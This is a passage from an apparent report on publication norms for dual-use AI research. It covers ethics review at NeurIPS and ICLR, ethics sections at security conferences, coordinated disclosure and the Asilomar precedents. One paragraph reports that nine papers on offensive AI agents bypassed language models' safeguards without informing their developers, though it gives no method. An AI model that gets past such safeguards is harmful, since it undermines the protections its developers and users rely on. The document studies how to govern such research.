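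The most common themes in that sample were bias (24% of statements), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Deliberate misuse seems to have received less attention. In the full collection, "malicious" occurs 113 times and "privacy" 403 times. Word counts are a rough guide, but they suggest authors thought more about the flaws of their own systems than about people who might abuse them.

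The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Several of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, and few other teams had such specialists. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards, so a long discussion of harms evidently did not keep a paper from succeeding.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed authors about the new requirement to write a broader impact statement. Just under half had spent less than an hour on their statement, and 16% had sought outside support. Some supporters of the requirement said its most valuable part was the thinking it prompted.

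Ashurst and colleagues concluded that authors had little reason to put more work into their statements, because NeurIPS had set no standard of quality and given only brief guidance, and writing the statements took time from other work. They thought a single year was too short to judge what such statements could achieve. Their collection also leaves out rejected papers, so it cannot show whether reviewers marked papers down for poor statements.

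NeurIPS tried out ethics review in the same year. Reviewers could raise an ethics flag, which sent a submission to specialists for a separate assessment. The organizers initially gave these specialists something close to a veto, explaining in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from both the ethics and the technical reviewers.

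The trial was small. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 submissions that year, and its 22 ethics reviewers assessed only the 13 flagged papers that had already done well in technical review. The conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions such as rewriting the impact statement or removing a problematic dataset.

The organizers' summary of these results did not explain what was wrong with the four rejected papers. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, accepted that there could be legitimate reasons for rejection, such as a breach of professional ethics. But it warned of a "fine line" between such cases and rejecting a paper because reviewers dislike its question or results. A reader asked whether the criteria were public.

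### The guidelines and checklist of 2021

NeurIPS first published ethics guidelines in 2021. A committee of machine learning researchers, AI ethicists and legal scholars drafted them, starting from the previous year's instructions to ethics reviewers. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) describes two parts. One covers downstream consequences, such as whether a method could directly help someone injure people, and the other covers how researchers work, including consent and the handling of personal data.

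NeurIPS also replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist at the end of each submission. One question was whether the authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. They could answer yes, no or not applicable, and a "no" was not a ground for rejection. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors had asked for more guidance and more freedom in where to discuss these matters. The organizers put the checklist into the paper template so that authors would see it while writing. They told reviewers to reward candor about harms, which the Partnership on AI also recommended a few weeks later.

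The checklist gave authors a clearer prompt to discuss harm but a weaker obligation to do so. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS extended the limit from eight pages to nine to make room, but authors could use the extra page for another experiment. The discussion could also appear anywhere in a paper, which made it harder for outsiders to check what authors wrote.

Organizers in other parts of the field copied the checklist. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* announced a version for a leading conference on language technology in 2022, based largely on the NeurIPS checklist. Authors had to complete it for their paper to appear at the conference. Some security conferences have gone further and require a section on ethics.

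### How reliably reviewers notice a problem

The 2021 ethics review was much larger than the trial. NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned them to every flagged paper, including those with little chance of acceptance, because the organizers wanted to educate authors as well as catch bad papers. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or about 3%. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, and all eight were published. It rejected one because the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes in time.

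A separate experiment at the same conference showed how consistent the flags were. NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Purely random flagging would have produced an expected overlap of less than one paper, so the flags were not purely random. Even so, whether a paper went to ethics review depended largely on which reviewers it was assigned.

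The specialist ethics reviewers often disagreed with each other too. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers judged the paper free of ethical issues in about 35% of cases, only one did in about 26%, and neither did in the remaining 39%.

Reviewers flagged some papers for reasons unrelated to ethics, either badly presented results or suspected plagiarism, which the organizers had mistakenly listed as a reason to flag. The organizers also searched all the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers had missed, on surveillance and on generating faces and voices.

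The problems continued in 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 103 of the 419 papers flagged in the main part of the conference had no apparent ethical issue. The review form had no space for reviewers to explain a flag, so the specialists sometimes had to guess what the concern was.

In 2023 NeurIPS began requiring reviewers who flagged a paper for ethics review to name at least one area of concern. Reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.8% of submissions, down from 4.4% the year before. NeurIPS (2023) took the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The new requirement is at least as good an explanation, because in 2022 reviewers had flagged 80 main-track papers without naming any area.

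Few of these flags concerned misuse. The category closest to misuse, "inappropriate potential applications and impact", accounted for 76 of the 12,345 submissions to the main part of the conference in 2023, or about 0.6%. Concerns about discrimination, bias and fairness accounted for 122. Misuse flags may be uncommon because dangerous papers are rare at NeurIPS, or because technical reviewers do not recognize them.

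Ethics reviewers did find some work of this kind, which in 2021 included text and image generators that could serve disinformation campaigns, and attacks on AI systems in public use whose operators had not been adequately warned. The usual remedy was to add a discussion to the paper, but reviewers sometimes recommended restricting the distribution of code or data.

### What the NeurIPS code asks of authors

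NeurIPS drafted a code of ethics in 2022 and adopted it in 2023. Unlike ACM's code, it has rules about specific kinds of hazardous publication. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to "increase the lethality of weapons systems", and it prohibits the circulation of work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity.

The weapons rule depends on the researchers' purpose, so it excludes very little dual-use research, which by definition has a legitimate purpose. The toxic-molecule exercise would probably pass, since its researchers wanted to warn people about misuse. The code's reading list includes their paper. The rule on illegal activity could exclude much more if organizers read it literally, because criminals can use many ordinary security findings.

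Two other provisions cover the form and timing of publication. Authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should provide safeguards, such as giving access only to users who accept a code of conduct. Authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. This second rule is workable for an attack on one company's chatbot but harder to apply to an attack that succeeds against most models, including downloadable ones, because no owner can repair every downloaded copy.

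Under the code, authors also have a duty to publish enough information with every submission for others to reproduce its results, which can include code, data, model weights or a description of the computing resources. Authors can often fulfill both duties by describing a method fully and restricting access to the trained model. This does not help if the method itself is hazardous, and neither the code nor ECML PKDD's rules specify which duty takes priority in that case.

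### A flagged paper's route in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) set out the following process in its handbook for authors and reviewers:

1. The authors submit the paper with a completed checklist. They may already have posted it as a preprint.
2. A reviewer flags the paper for a possible violation of the code. The area chair, who oversees the paper's reviewers, can also do this.
3. Ethics reviewers comment on the paper's risks.
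4. The authors read the comments and can respond to them. The technical reviewers and the area chair consider the comments in their own deliberations.
5. The program committee accepts or rejects the paper. Ethics reviewers cannot reject it, but in extreme cases the program chairs can do so on ethical grounds, however good the science.

The ethics reviewers are volunteers who take up to five papers each. In 2026 they had two weeks in July for most of their reviews and three more weeks for late requests. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS stressed that the process was not disciplinary and that rejection was rare. When it had rejected papers for gross violations, it had given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

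Technical reviewers apply more routine pressure through their scores, which can reduce a paper's chances without involving an ethics specialist. On the 2026 scale of one to six, a paper should receive a five or six only if it has no unaddressed ethical considerations, and such considerations can also justify the lowest score.

NeurIPS lists penalties for violating the code, including withdrawing a paper's publication status, informing the authors' employers and sharing the authors' names with other conferences.

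NeurIPS keeps ethics flags confidential and lets authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This avoids drawing attention to dangerous work but, like ACM's confidentiality, leaves other researchers with few precedents.

Like NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) are leading general conferences, and all three have introduced similar measures, including ethics statements, checklists and flags. They differ mainly in how they handle rejected papers. NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper only if its authors agree, whereas ICLR publishes every submission and its reviews after the decisions. If ICLR rejects a paper as dangerous, readers may therefore find both the paper and a reviewer's explanation of the danger in the conference's own records. This adds what Bostrom calls an attention hazard to the original risk.

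### What authors do after a rejection

ICLR's openness let researchers study what later happens to flagged papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) covers 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers flagged 2,498 of the submissions. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026.

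Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. The researchers searched a large index of academic work for later versions of these papers, allowing for changes of title and authorship. They read the 601 most promising matches and confirmed 446 as resubmissions of the same project. For each resubmission, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

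| What changed in relation to the flag | Resubmissions |
|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as claims or the discussion of harms | 153 |
| Procedures and methods | 57 |
| Primarily procedures, such as consent, data access or release | 14 |
| Primarily methods, such as data, models or experiments | 5 |

In 370 cases (83%), the authors had therefore left the criticized methods and procedures unchanged. In the other 76 (17%), they had taken steps such as removing personal identifiers, obtaining approval from a review board, adding safety tests or changing how they released their data.

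Nishi and colleagues then read the complete review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores. Some of these concessions were missing from the later version, which went to new reviewers who might not know about the ethics flag. The researchers therefore recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they submit a paper elsewhere.

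In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the rest discussed technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who raised it scored the paper higher than the others did. Authors who want a rejected paper accepted elsewhere have good reason to fix the technical problems first.

The team invited 25 authors to an interview, and three agreed. One said peer review was "mostly to filter out papers" and described changes that were largely extra tables and metrics. Another saw review as an "editorial process". This author's team had cut a disputed part of the paper and rewritten the introduction, but had also recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labeling. The third compared review to a coin flip, and had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

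The study is the best evidence so far on whether ethics flags have lasting effects, but it does not measure how authors respond to misuse warnings in particular, because it combines all ethics flags, including those about fairness, privacy and research practice. An author can deal with a privacy complaint by deleting names from a dataset, but there may be no similar way to fix a dangerous method. A smaller share of authors may therefore make real changes after a misuse flag than after other flags.

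The researchers also could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest response. They traced about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers, and the rest may include some that were abandoned for this reason. They studied only ICLR, although they expect similar behavior at other conferences. They conducted three interviews, too few to show how common the suggested explanations are.

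Some flags were also probably mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2022, about a quarter of the flagged papers in the main part of the conference had no apparent ethical issue. If ICLR's reviewers made similar errors, leaving the research unchanged was sometimes the right response. However, comparing two versions of a paper does not show why it was changed, so some of the 76 substantial changes may have had nothing to do with the flag.

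### Review as a filter

Nishi and colleagues judged ethics review by whether it redirects research. Its defenders can reply that a publication norm is meant only to influence what becomes public and in what form. By that standard, some of the changes that Nishi and colleagues class as rhetorical are successes. Hecht and colleagues wanted authors to discuss harms, not necessarily to change their methods. Just over half of the resubmissions (229 of 446) included some change related to the concern. Nishi and colleagues also accept that narrower claims, clearer limitations and safer release plans are valuable.

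About 640 of the flagged ICLR submissions were neither rejected nor withdrawn, and Nishi and colleagues also did not examine how their authors responded. A conference has the most control over papers it wants to publish, because it can make acceptance depend on changes, as NeurIPS did successfully in 2021. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* reports that the language conference accepted seven papers conditionally that year, but most of the conditions concerned research on human subjects, which is a matter of research ethics rather than misuse.

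Ethics review may also have effects beyond the papers it examines. Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford University cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their own internal reviews. This evidence comes from people who ran the NeurIPS process, but internal reviews can take place before a project begins, so encouraging them is a plausible way for a conference to influence research that its own reviewers see too late.

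Critics worry that the procedure can become a substitute for a decision. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that documents recording "due consideration" can let institutions feel they have met their responsibilities while changing nothing. Their concern is the military use of AI, and they want institutions to have a formal veto over how others use or receive research, but not over its publication. NeurIPS's program chairs can already veto publication in the conference's own proceedings, but they rarely do.

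Conditional acceptance is a milder power, and it is most useful when the authors still control the source of the danger, such as an unreleased model or dataset. If the danger is a method they have already described on arXiv, a conference can usually get no more than a better discussion of the risks.

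## Mandatory ethics sections at security conferences

Computer security researchers routinely publish attacks, and their conferences have gone further than NeurIPS or ICLR in making authors account for the risks. In 2025 the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the field's four leading conferences, began rejecting without review any paper that lacked an ethics section. The other three are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM's Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Security researchers also have an older custom for deciding when to publish a dangerous finding, called coordinated disclosure.

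### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets a stranger take control of a home router. Coordinated disclosure usually goes as follows:

1. The researcher privately tells the manufacturer. If the flaw affects many companies' products, the researcher may go to a coordinator such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.
2. The manufacturer confirms the flaw and starts work on a repair. The two sides agree on a date for publication.
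3. The manufacturer sends the repair to its customers.
4. The researcher publishes the flaw, by which time many of the routers are safe.

In its 2025 ethics guidelines, USENIX explains why researchers should report a flaw before publishing it. Publishing first lets attackers use the flaw before anyone has repaired it, but if the researcher tells nobody, an attacker may still discover it independently. USENIX therefore expects authors to report a flaw as soon as they find it. It may reject a paper if its authors have not done so before submission and have no convincing reason for waiting. Authors can also ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the conference opens, which in 2026 could add several months for repairs.

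In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026), security researchers said that disclosure was probably the area where their field had the most experience and the most potential for rules. They still wanted room for exceptions, such as when a company had broken an earlier agreement on timing or a hardware maker needed a long time to change its products.

### Findings that nobody can patch

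The procedure depends on someone who is responsible for the flawed product and can repair it and get the repair to users. A company that runs a chatbot can do this, but it cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

A general method is harder to handle. Suppose a researcher builds an AI program that finds software flaws faster than earlier programs, and tries it on 20 products. The researcher can report each flaw to the company concerned, wait for the repairs and then publish. But the paper still shows readers how to build a program that finds new flaws in other products, and no company can issue a repair for that. It is also unclear how long the researcher should wait, because no single event would make publication safe.

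In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX treats innovations with both good and bad uses, such as faster ways to find software flaws, separately from the flaws themselves. It specifies whom authors should tell about a flaw and when. It asks researchers to think broadly about the effects of a dual-use method when they choose a project and when they publish, but sets out no procedure.

### The Menlo Report and two scandals

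In 2009 researchers who studied computer networks disagreed about whether they could ethically infiltrate botnets, which are groups of computers that criminals have hijacked. The debate led to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It sets out four principles for research on information and communication technology:

- respect for persons, including their right to informed consent
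- beneficence, which means weighing harms against benefits and reducing the harms
- justice, or a fair distribution of burdens and benefits
- respect for law and the public interest

Conferences were slow to adopt the Menlo Report. Hantke and colleagues found that none of the four mentioned it in a call for papers until 2022. The researchers they interviewed thought the report was hard to act on and too focused on the problems of its time.

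Two controversial studies, Encore and "Hypocrite Commits", drew more attention. Encore, a 2015 project, measured web censorship through ordinary people's browsers and raised fears for users in countries with repressive governments. For "Hypocrite Commits", University of Minnesota researchers deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system without its developers' consent. IEEE S&P accepted the paper for its 2021 conference, and the developers objected. Nine of the 20 researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed cited this case when explaining why conferences had become stricter, although one considered it only a catalyst.

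Both scandals were mainly about research ethics. Critics objected to what the researchers had done during the study, and neither case involved an outsider misusing a published result. The rules that followed also cover misuse, but the field adopted them largely in response to the concerns about research ethics.

IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022. As at NeurIPS, reviewers flag a paper, committee members question the authors and give advice, and the program chairs decide. USENIX Security added philosophers to its committee in 2025 and paired them with technical members.

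### The required section and the first rejections

For its 2025 conference, USENIX told authors to discuss ethics even if they thought it did not apply to their work. It gave them an extra page for this and for explaining how they would share their data and code. Authors also had to declare to USENIX that they had considered the ethics of their research and that their plans after publication were ethical.

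According to Hantke and colleagues, the new requirement surprised many authors and led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first of the year's two submission cycles, mainly because of missing ethics sections. Doupé (2025), in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, quotes the program chairs' count of 350 administrative rejections among 2,385 submissions, with 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. These figures are consistent with the reported rate but do not confirm the reason, because they cover every kind of breach of the submission rules. For 245 rejections to exceed 20%, the first cycle must have received fewer than 1,225 papers, about half the year's total. The rate in the second cycle would then have been about 9% at most.

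The fall suggests that authors quickly learned to follow the rules, but the instructions had also become clearer. In a summary of changes from August 2024, USENIX listed new ethics guidelines and an extra page for discussing ethics, which a hurried author could have read as optional. For the second cycle, USENIX specified a section titled "Ethics considerations" immediately before the references.

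The chairs could easily enforce this penalty because they only had to check whether a paper included the section. The penalty had little to do with how dangerous the paper was, so a harmless paper could fail for omitting the section, and a hazardous paper that included it still went on to the reviewers.

In 2026 USENIX asked for more substance. Authors had to write a separate appendix of up to a page, and the chairs could reject a paper if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly titled. By default, it had to cover:

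- **Stakeholders:** the people and organizations that the research could affect, including society at large
- **Impacts:** the possible harms of doing the research and of publishing it, now and in the future
- **Mitigations:** what the authors did to reduce the harms, and which harms remained
- **Decisions:** why the authors went ahead with the research, and why they decided to publish it

Authors therefore had to defend publication as a separate decision, and USENIX reminded them that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. USENIX also addressed the conflict between openness and caution more directly than the NeurIPS code does. Authors had to share their data and code with reviewers, but could withhold material that attackers might use before defenses were in place, if they explained why. However, USENIX let authors post preprints during the review, so a paper could already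 be public by the time a reviewer read the reasons for publishing it.

Researchers at Purdue and Carnegie Mellon universities wrote *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) to help authors meet the new requirement. One of them, Paschal Amusuo, admitted in Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* to having considered risks only when writing up a paper, and said the rules pushed researchers to consider them while planning a project. If many researchers did this, the requirement would reduce the main weakness of conference review, which is that it comes after the work is finished. So far the evidence is mostly personal impressions like Amusuo's.

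### Inconsistent rules and reluctant authors

Hantke and colleagues analyzed 99 calls for papers from the four conferences, the oldest from 1998, and 37 review forms from 2019 onwards. They also interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. They asked what the ethics rules were for, since the conferences had never clearly explained this, and sorted the answers into four groups of goals:

- preventing harm to the outside world
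- developing shared norms in the research community
- guiding individual authors and reviewers
- protecting the field's reputation, and in extreme cases its conference organizers from legal liability

If a conference only wants to keep harmful papers out of its proceedings, it needs good reviewers and the power to reject papers. Requiring an ethics section in every paper makes more sense if the goal is to educate authors. Two interviewees thought the conferences had already achieved their aims, and they were the only two who did not mention the research community among the goals.

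The four conferences adopted different rules at different times. The last column of the table comes from a later revision of *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025), which compared the 2026 calls for papers.

| Conference | First mentioned ethics in its call for papers | Who examines flagged papers | Separate ethics section in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 2013 | Ethics committee | Required |
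| NDSS | 2015 | Ethics committee | Conditional or encouraged |
| IEEE S&P | 2017 | Ethics committee | Required |
| CCS | 2017 | Chairs of each subject track | Conditional or encouraged |

One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another. Half of the interviewees complained that the guidelines changed every year, and a senior researcher blamed this on program chairs who each wanted to try something new. Hantke and colleagues recommend shared policies and a joint steering body. ACM CCS has already referred its 2026 authors to the USENIX policy for detailed guidance.

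Two interviewees were not worried that authors could take a rejected paper elsewhere, because publications at lesser venues count for little in an academic career. This is a good reason to expect the threat of rejection to influence authors, but it is less reassuring about misuse, since an attacker can learn just as much from a paper at a minor conference.

Opinions of the mandatory section were mixed. More than half of the interviewees said ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. Supporters argued that the worst problems occur in papers whose authors do not realize that ethics is relevant, so a voluntary section would miss those papers. But one program chair reported that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of strict rejections. Two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher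 feared that strict enforcement would encourage minimal effort, much as complicated password rules led people to reuse passwords.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these habits are. People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most, so perfunctory sections may be more common than the interviews suggest.

### Recognizing misuse without preventing it

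Happe and Cito studied how authors address misuse in papers that introduce AI agents for attacking computer systems, usually for security testing. They first posted the study in June 2025, and the 2026 revision covers 54 papers. In 57% of the papers, the authors acknowledged that their work was dual-use. In only 15% did they report a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the agent or advising defenders on how to resist AI attackers. In 91%, they described precautions for their own experiments, such as an isolated test network.

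The 15% may be too low, because some authors could have withheld their code for safety without saying so. The share rose to 70% when Happe and Cito also counted general security advice and every paper with no released code. The true figure is probably between the two.

Coordinated disclosure seldom applied to these papers, because most of the agents used known kinds of attack. Only one paper reported a new software flaw, and its authors told the manufacturer. But in nine papers the researchers bypassed a language model's safeguards, and none mentioned reporting this to the model's developer. A developer might have been able to act on such a report, so the researchers missed some opportunities for useful disclosure.

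Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether the rules work. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by documenting harms. Under USENIX's 2026 requirements, for example, an author could list misuse as an unmitigated harm, explain the decision to publish anyway and still have a complete appendix, though a reviewer might object to the reasoning. Happe and Cito would require authors to explain how they are releasing their software and how defenders can protect themselves against it.

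### A looser rule for 2027

The strict requirement at USENIX Security lasted for two conferences. In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX only "strongly encouraged" authors to include an ethics section. Reviewers will still assess every paper's ethics, including its implications, and the conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, so that authors and reviewers can concentrate on new or substantial risks. The Partnership on AI had recommended proportionate effort for similar reasons.

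The new policy should reduce copied text and addresses the complaint that a few bad papers had created extra work for everyone. But authors who don't realize that their work raises ethical questions can now leave the section out, and reviewers will have to notice the problem without it. USENIX still requires every paper to have an appendix on sharing data and code.

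## Calls for an Asilomar-style consensus

Ethics rules differ between conferences and change from year to year. Some researchers want the field to agree on common rules at one meeting, as geneticists did in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. The geneticists were discussing recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Several groups have since met at Asilomar to discuss AI or proposed similar meetings elsewhere. The 1975 agreement had force because a major funder enforced it, and none of these groups had such a funder.

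### From a pause to a condition of funding

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some scientists feared it might cause cancer in people. A colleague at another laboratory called Berg to ask why he was planning this. Berg dismissed the worry at first but dropped the experiment a few months later, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

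More scientists raised concerns in 1973, and the US National Academy of Sciences formed a committee chaired by Berg. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking researchers to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments. The letter led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology, according to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024). The committee also called for an international meeting, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recount in their conference report. About 140 scientists attended, most of them molecular biologists, along with a few lawyers and journalists.

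They agreed that most of the research should resume with safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out two principles. Researchers should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement describes four levels:

| Risk | Kind of experiment | Examples of precautions |
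|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are small and well understood | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The new organism is unlikely to be more dangerous than the original | Access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| Moderate | The new organism could well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes inside, weakened organisms |
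| High | The damage could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste |

The level of precaution depended largely on the source of the DNA. Combining genes from bacteria that already exchange them in nature needed only minimal precautions. Copying DNA from apes or monkeys required at least a moderate-risk laboratory, because it might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would do less harm. The participants wanted scientists to defer some experiments, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

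The 1975 Asilomar statement restricts experiments, not publication. A geneticist whose laboratory met its safety requirements could publish every result. A conference on publishing AI research would therefore have to decide whether to restrict publication, a question the 1975 participants did not address.

At first the statement was only advice for scientists to follow until national authorities wrote their own rules. Sixteen months later, on June 23, 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for its own laboratories and the researchers it funded, effective the same day (NIH, 1976). The guidelines were not law, but the Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that an agency could enforce them on anyone who received its money. Other federal agencies then agreed to make compliance a condition of their funding too.

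The guidelines did not bind companies without federal money, but some followed them voluntarily (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The NIH later relaxed many of the rules, and Imperiale and Casadevall say this was because experience had shown the early fears to be greatly overstated. *Scientific slop*, a critique of how science governs its use of AI, instead attributes the change to competitive pressure. Both may have contributed, but the relaxation fit the original plan, since the 1975 statement called for strict protection at first and regular reassessment.

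### Conditions that AI research does not share

The 1975 Asilomar conference was small, and Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that more than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024. The difference in size matters less than it seems, because most molecular biologists took no part in the Asilomar debate either. The participants did not need their agreement, because the NIH could apply the rules to them anyway. An AI conference could be just as small, but someone would need the power to impose its conclusions on everyone else.

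American geneticists relied heavily on federal grants, whereas the leading AI companies pay for their own research. Berg warned in 2008 that it would be "too late" for scientists to agree on regulation once corporate researchers dominated a field. People at a reunion in 2000, including many of the original organizers, already thought the Asilomar model no longer suited genetics, partly because of commercial conflicts of interest.

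Companies do not always resist such rules, however. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology around Boston, describes how firms and their investors came to welcome local laws on recombinant DNA because the laws made regulation predictable. The number of these laws grew even as fears about the technology faded. But they were laws, backed by local governments. Companies could also comply with safety rules and still sell their products, which a rule against releasing a model would make harder.

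Geneticists could also contain the material they worked with. Inspectors can check a laboratory's air locks, and weakened bacteria stay weak when other laboratories use them. AI developers can't be sure that a model anyone can download will stay as safe as it was when released. The developers of Evo 2, a model that predicts and generates genetic sequences, left known human viruses out of its training data. Within a month of its publication, a user had added data on human viruses and posted the altered model on GitHub, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

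Geneticists could define the experiments they were worried about, because a researcher knew whether an experiment used recombinant DNA and which organism the DNA came from. AI researchers have no comparable test. A US executive order once required developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but Bommasani finds researchers divided over whether computing power is a good measure of risk. The drug-design software in the toxic-molecule exercise would have fallen far below that threshold. Crowcroft's *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, a single presentation slide, compares AI to recombinant DNA and calls it "too dangerous to let loose". A conference would have to specify which AI research is too dangerous before it could write rules.

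Geneticists also had a personal reason for caution, since an escaped microbe would probably infect laboratory staff first. A researcher who publishes a dangerous AI method usually faces no greater risk from it than anyone else does.

### Weapons, ethics and the public

The organizers of the 1975 conference excluded biological weapons from the discussion. David Baltimore, one of them, told participants that recombinant DNA might be the most potent technology yet for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to address it. A working group nevertheless proposed an international ban on genetically altering microbes for military purposes. The organizers left the proposal out of the final statement. Baltimore explained that participants disagreed about whether it raised a philosophical question about freedom of inquiry.

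Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, an expert on both bacterial genetics and biological weapons, was not at the Asilomar conference. The participants also did not know that the Soviet Union had already started a weapons program using recombinant DNA.

This omission limits what AI researchers can learn from Asilomar. The geneticists planned mainly for accidents, whereas publication norms for AI are largely meant to guard against hostile readers. Containment, which can keep a microbe from escaping, cannot stop such a reader from repeating a published experiment.

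The conference also involved few critics from outside molecular biology. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, submitted a document but sent nobody. One member later said that including a single left-wing critic among 150 people would have been "a set-up". The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a group critical of genetic engineering, objected that the meeting considered "the means, not the ends". Before Asilomar, American debate had centered on whether people should alter human nature. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, finds that attention then moved to regulation and the accidental release of microbes.

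Blue and Hogan argue that Asilomar-style meetings let experts define a problem as technical and leave the public to accept their answer. The criticism is fair, but the narrow agenda probably also made agreement possible. Berg attributed the conference's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. A broader meeting might have had more legitimacy, but it would have been less likely to produce a single set of rules in four days.

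### The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held an invitation-only conference on AI at Asilomar. Participants developed the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles*, which cover research, ethics and longer-term issues and have since collected 5,720 signatures.

None of the Asilomar AI Principles covers when to delay or withhold research. The closest, "Research Culture", calls for cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers. Another requires planning for and mitigating risks in proportion to their expected impact. These two principles conflict when a result is dangerous, as do principles in the Montréal Declaration and the ACM code.

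The principles bind their signatories only morally, and it is hard to say what would count as a breach. They give no funder or regulator a role in enforcement. The institute published doubts about its own transparency principle in *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*. One interviewee, Susan Schneider of the University of Connecticut, expected some organizations, including governments, to ignore the principle, and suggested that regulatory agencies might help.

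Blue and Hogan also criticize the principles as vague and the conference as dominated by people with a financial interest in AI. They argue that its focus on distant catastrophes diverted attention from existing harms, such as discrimination. For publication norms, vagueness is the most serious of these faults, because vague principles are little help to someone deciding whether to release a model, no matter who wrote them.

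### Commitments from protein designers

Later efforts in biology had narrower subjects. In July 2022, two of the researchers behind the toxic-molecule exercise and two colleagues published a short article about it, *A teachable moment for dual-use*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). The four came from the drug company, King's College London and a Swiss government laboratory. They included both people who build such tools and people who study weapons.

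It was an article, so it did not bind anyone, including its authors' employers. Its publication record lists an NIH grant, which suggests that a funding condition like the one in 1976 could have applied to this company. But the 1976 rules would not have covered the exercise, which was done entirely on a computer.

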